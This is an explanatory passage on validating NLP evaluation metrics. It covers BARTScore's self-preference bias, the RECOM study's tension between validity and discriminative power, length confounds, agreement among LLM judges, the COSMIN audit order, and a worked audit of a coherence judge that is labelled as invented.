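BARTScore does well on both agreement across systems and shuffling, but it has a bias that neither check reveals. It scores a summary by its probability under BART, a language model that also wrote some of the summaries. Steen and Markert looked separately at pairs in which the generally weaker system had written the better summary. In these pairs too, BARTScore almost always scored BART's summary higher, although the experts had rated the other one higher.

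### What RECOM measured

RECOM, the June 2026 study of Reddit answers by Krishnappa and colleagues, found a similar disagreement between checks across a set of metrics. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered questions from the AskReddit forum in under 50 words. The questions date from September 2025, after the models' training had ended. The study kept the 11,528 questions that no model refused to answer. Each metric compared a model's answer with every direct human reply, a median of 14 per question.

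As a baseline, the researchers paired each question's replies with a model's answer to a different question. These random pairs reuse the same answers as the real pairs, so average length and fluency are identical and a word count would show no difference.

The study reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation. It defines validity as the effect size between real and random pairs, and discriminative power as the largest effect size between any two models. Counting significant differences would have been less useful, because with 11,528 questions, even a paired effect size of 0.02 is significant at the 0.05 level before correction.

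| Measure | Real against random pairs | Largest difference between models | Same difference, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | About 2 | Under 0.1 | Not reported |
| BERTScore precision | About 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| MoverScore | Between the two above | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| LLM judges: relevance | 3.2 to 3.5 | 0.40 to 0.57 | Not reported |
| LLM judges: faithfulness | 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.10 to 0.16 | Not reported |

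Cosine similarity separated real from random pairs, averaging about 29% for real pairs and 5% for random ones. But the five models' averages all fell between 28.6% and 29.2%.

BERTScore precision measures how well some human reply covers the tokens in the model's answer, which favours short answers. Qwen2.5 averaged 11.9 words and scored highest, while Llama 3.1 averaged 32.8 words and scored lowest. The full ranking almost exactly matched the order from shortest to longest answers. When the researchers controlled for length across all five models' answers, the largest difference fell from 0.63 to 0.09. MoverScore, which also compares embeddings word by word, hardly changed.

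Three LLM judges from different developers scored answers to 1,000 of the questions on a scale of 1 to 5. For relevance they saw only the question and the answer, and for faithfulness they also saw up to 50 human replies. On relevance, real pairs averaged 4.07 to 4.59 and random pairs about 1.2. The judges separated the models only weakly on faithfulness and better on relevance, where they favoured the models with longer answers. BERTScore precision and the judges' relevance scores therefore ranked the models in roughly opposite orders, and length seems to have influenced both.

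The judges also agreed closely with one another, with Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for faithfulness. But half of the items were random pairs, which all three judges scored near 1. Agreement on these obvious cases raises alpha without showing that the judges agree about which of two real answers is better.

### Is there a tradeoff?

Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that validity and discriminative power trade off, because no metric was strong on both and those better at one tended to be worse at the other. They suggest the cause is how developers train the embedding models behind cosine similarity. The training pulls sentences on the same topic together and pushes unrelated ones apart, so five relevant answers to a question all end up close to its replies. This is plausible, but testing it would require an otherwise similar embedding model without that training.

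The study's control for length weakens the case for a tradeoff between validity and discriminative power. BERTScore precision is the main example of a metric with low validity and high discriminative power, but after controlling for length it is weak on both, and MoverScore is better than it on both. The evidence for a tradeoff is then mainly the contrast between cosine similarity and MoverScore. However, the control may also remove some real differences in quality, because there are only five models and their typical lengths differ greatly.

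There are also few independent metrics. The study computed 21 scores, but they come from about eight methods, and 13 of them are versions of BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. The raw and rescaled versions of BERTScore have identical effect sizes because rescaling only shifts and stretches the scores. If each method independently had a one-in-three chance of being high on validity and the same chance of being high on discriminative power, there would be a 39% chance that none of the eight was high on both. Krishnappa and colleagues themselves describe the tradeoff as a qualitative pattern.

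They acknowledge that their measure of validity is also limited. Separating real from random pairs shows that a metric responds to an answer's topic, but gives little evidence that it measures the answer's quality. A dull or mistaken answer about breakfast is still closer to replies about breakfast than to replies about video games. The topic-similarity metric from the first table would do very well on this test.

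The most serious problem is that nobody knows the correct order of the five models. If they are about equally good, their nearly equal cosine similarity scores are correct, and a metric that separates them is responding to something other than quality. The small differences the judges found in faithfulness fit this explanation, but they could also mean that the judges are insensitive to real differences in quality.

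Krishnappa and colleagues reply that every metric scored the same outputs, so the tradeoff must be a property of the metrics and not of the models. They are right that the answers alone cannot explain why cosine similarity and BERTScore gave different results, but this does not show which metric was right. If a perfect quality metric and a word count scored answers of different lengths from five equally good models, the word count would separate the models and the perfect metric would correctly not separate them. As the researchers acknowledge, they would need models with a known difference in quality to show that cosine similarity lacks discriminative power.

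Older data on a similar task provides a partial test. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (Liu, Zhou and Wilson, 2021) compared ten metrics on two sets of dialogues. It measured discriminative power as the share of 253 system pairs that a randomised Tukey test separated. It also measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the response people preferred, which is a closer measure of quality than RECOM's comparison with random pairs.

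| Metric | Support forum: pairs separated | Support forum: agreement with people | Wikipedia dialogues: pairs separated | Wikipedia dialogues: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 65.6% | 55.7% | 56.9% | 94.0% |
| BERTScore | 60.5% | 56.8% | 64.8% | 90.8% |
| Embedding average | 46.2% | 53.7% | 58.9% | 79.1% |
| BERT-RUBER | 36.4% | 73.0% | 40.3% | 68.6% |

On the support forum, BERT-RUBER, a trained metric, separated the fewest systems but agreed best with people, which is consistent with a tradeoff between the two. On the Wikipedia dialogues, it did poorly at both. METEOR did comparatively well at both on each dataset. Across all ten metrics, the Spearman correlation between how well a metric separates systems and how well it agrees with people is 0.18 on the support forum and −0.20 on the Wikipedia dialogues. If the tradeoff were general, both correlations should be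 clearly negative.

Ten metrics are too few to rule out a moderate tradeoff, and the human preferences have flaws. On the support forum, they came from users' votes, and most metrics barely beat guessing. In the Wikipedia dialogues, the preferred text was the sentence a person had chosen to base a reply on, so it shared many words with that reply. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that more valid metrics generally have less discriminative power. RECOM more strongly supports reporting the two properties separately, including a random baseline, and checking whether differences between systems remain after controlling for length.

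### The order of an audit

Health researchers have a procedure for deciding whether a questionnaire is good enough to use when its checks disagree. *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024) starts with content, meaning whether the questions are relevant, complete and understandable. If there is strong evidence that the content is poor, the evaluation stops. Otherwise it continues to other properties, including reliability, agreement with an accepted standard and predictions about related measures. The order matters because some properties are more important than others and some are prerequisites for others.

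The guideline recommends a questionnaire only if high-quality evidence shows that every relevant property is sufficient. High-quality evidence that one property is insufficient is enough to recommend against it. In all other cases, the guideline makes no recommendation yet. This asymmetry also suits text metrics, since a good tie rate cannot make up for failing to detect shuffled sentences.

The guideline's numerical thresholds transfer less well. One requires a correlation of at least 0.70 with the accepted standard, which few text metrics reach on single outputs. Another requires at least 75% of predictions to be correct, but a coherence metric could meet it with easy predictions about spelling or length and still fail the only one about sentence order.

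Suppose a team wants to use an LLM judge that scores the coherence of news summaries from 0 to 1. The team defines coherence as sentences that follow from one another in a sensible order, and plans to use the scores to choose between summarisation systems. The checks start with the cheapest:

| Check | Data needed | Stop using the metric if | Narrow the claim if | Collect more data if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
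| 1. Content | The definition and the judge's prompt | Nothing in the prompt concerns coherence | The prompt covers only part of the definition | The prompt is too vague to tell |
| 2. Repeated scoring and ties | 200 summaries, several runs and prompt wordings | Rescoring changes scores as much as switching summaries | Many differences are within the noise | Wordings give conflicting results |
| 3. Known order | Edited copies of 200 summaries, checked by readers | The judge misses shuffling that readers notice | It detects only severe damage, or also reacts to unrelated damage | Readers disagree about the edits |
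| 4. Expert ratings | 600 summaries rated for four qualities | A word count agrees with the coherence ratings as well | Agreement with another quality is as high | The intervals are too wide to tell |
| 5. Separating systems | 12 systems on 1,000 articles, and reruns with new seeds | It reverses clearly different systems | It is reliable only for large differences | There are too few close pairs |

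All four bad metrics described at the start would fail the first check, but a sensible prompt is only weak evidence that a judge follows it. The check that a metric can separate systems comes last because separating them counts in its favour only if it measures the right thing. This check is still essential because, as *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) points out, a theoretically sound method is of no practical use if it cannot tell systems apart. That paper combines content, convergent and discriminant validity with sensitivity.

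### An audit with mixed results

The numbers in this example are invented. The judge's prompt matches the definition, so the team moves on to repeated scoring. Scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 across different summaries and 0.05 across prompt wordings for the same summary. The typical error in the difference between two scores is therefore 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. If the scores are normally distributed, about a third of random pairs of summaries differ by less than that. The team can still compare system averages, but it should not rank single summaries on small differences.

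In the known-order test, the judge scores the original above a fully shuffled copy in 93% of pairs. It does so in only 64% of pairs when the edit just swaps two neighbouring sentences and readers confirm that the swap does harm. With 200 pairs, 64% is better than chance but too low to rely on. Spelling mistakes lower the score by only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.15 for shuffling. The judge passes if the claim is narrowed to detecting badly disordered summaries.

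The experts rated summaries that 12 systems produced from 50 articles. Within articles, the judge's scores correlate at 0.45 with the coherence ratings and 0.43 with the relevance ratings. The 95% interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.05 to 0.09, so the team cannot tell which quality the judge's scores track more closely. The experts' ratings of the two qualities correlate at 0.60. If the judge responded only to coherence, its correlation with relevance would be about 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, or 0.34 if the coherence ratings have a reliability of 0.8. The observed 0.43 is higher than both values, which suggests that the judge also responds to relevance directly.

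More ratings would narrow the interval, but testing a new edit takes less work and is more informative. The team replaces an important sentence in each summary with a minor detail that fits just as smoothly, and readers confirm that the summaries still flow. The judge's score falls by 0.12, nearly as much as it did for shuffling. Together, the two kinds of evidence rule out calling the score a measure of coherence. The team can describe it as a mixture of coherence and relevance, or revise the judge and repeat the audit from the second check.

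The team keeps the mixed score and uses it to compare systems. After correction for multiple tests, the judge's scores differ significantly for 52 of the 66 system pairs (79%). They differ significantly in only 1 of 20 comparisons of a system with itself, so the significance test seems sound. The team also checks that the differences remain between summaries of similar length.

A useful system to add to the comparison is a nonsense generator, such as the one that came second on generative perplexity on a dataset used by Franca and Tong. A metric that ranks it near the top should not be used to choose systems. The team's judge ranks it last.

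Experts find a significant difference in overall quality for 30 of the 66 pairs, and the judge orders 26 of those 30 correctly. It is right on all 20 of the pairs that are furthest apart but on only six of the ten closest. Random guessing would get at least six of the ten right 38% of the time.

The team therefore uses the judge to reject clearly worse systems and keeps human ratings for close decisions. It also plans to collect 20 new close pairs. If the judge's true accuracy on such pairs is 80% and the pairs are independent, the judge has about an 80% chance of getting at least 15 right. Random guessing would rarely get that many.
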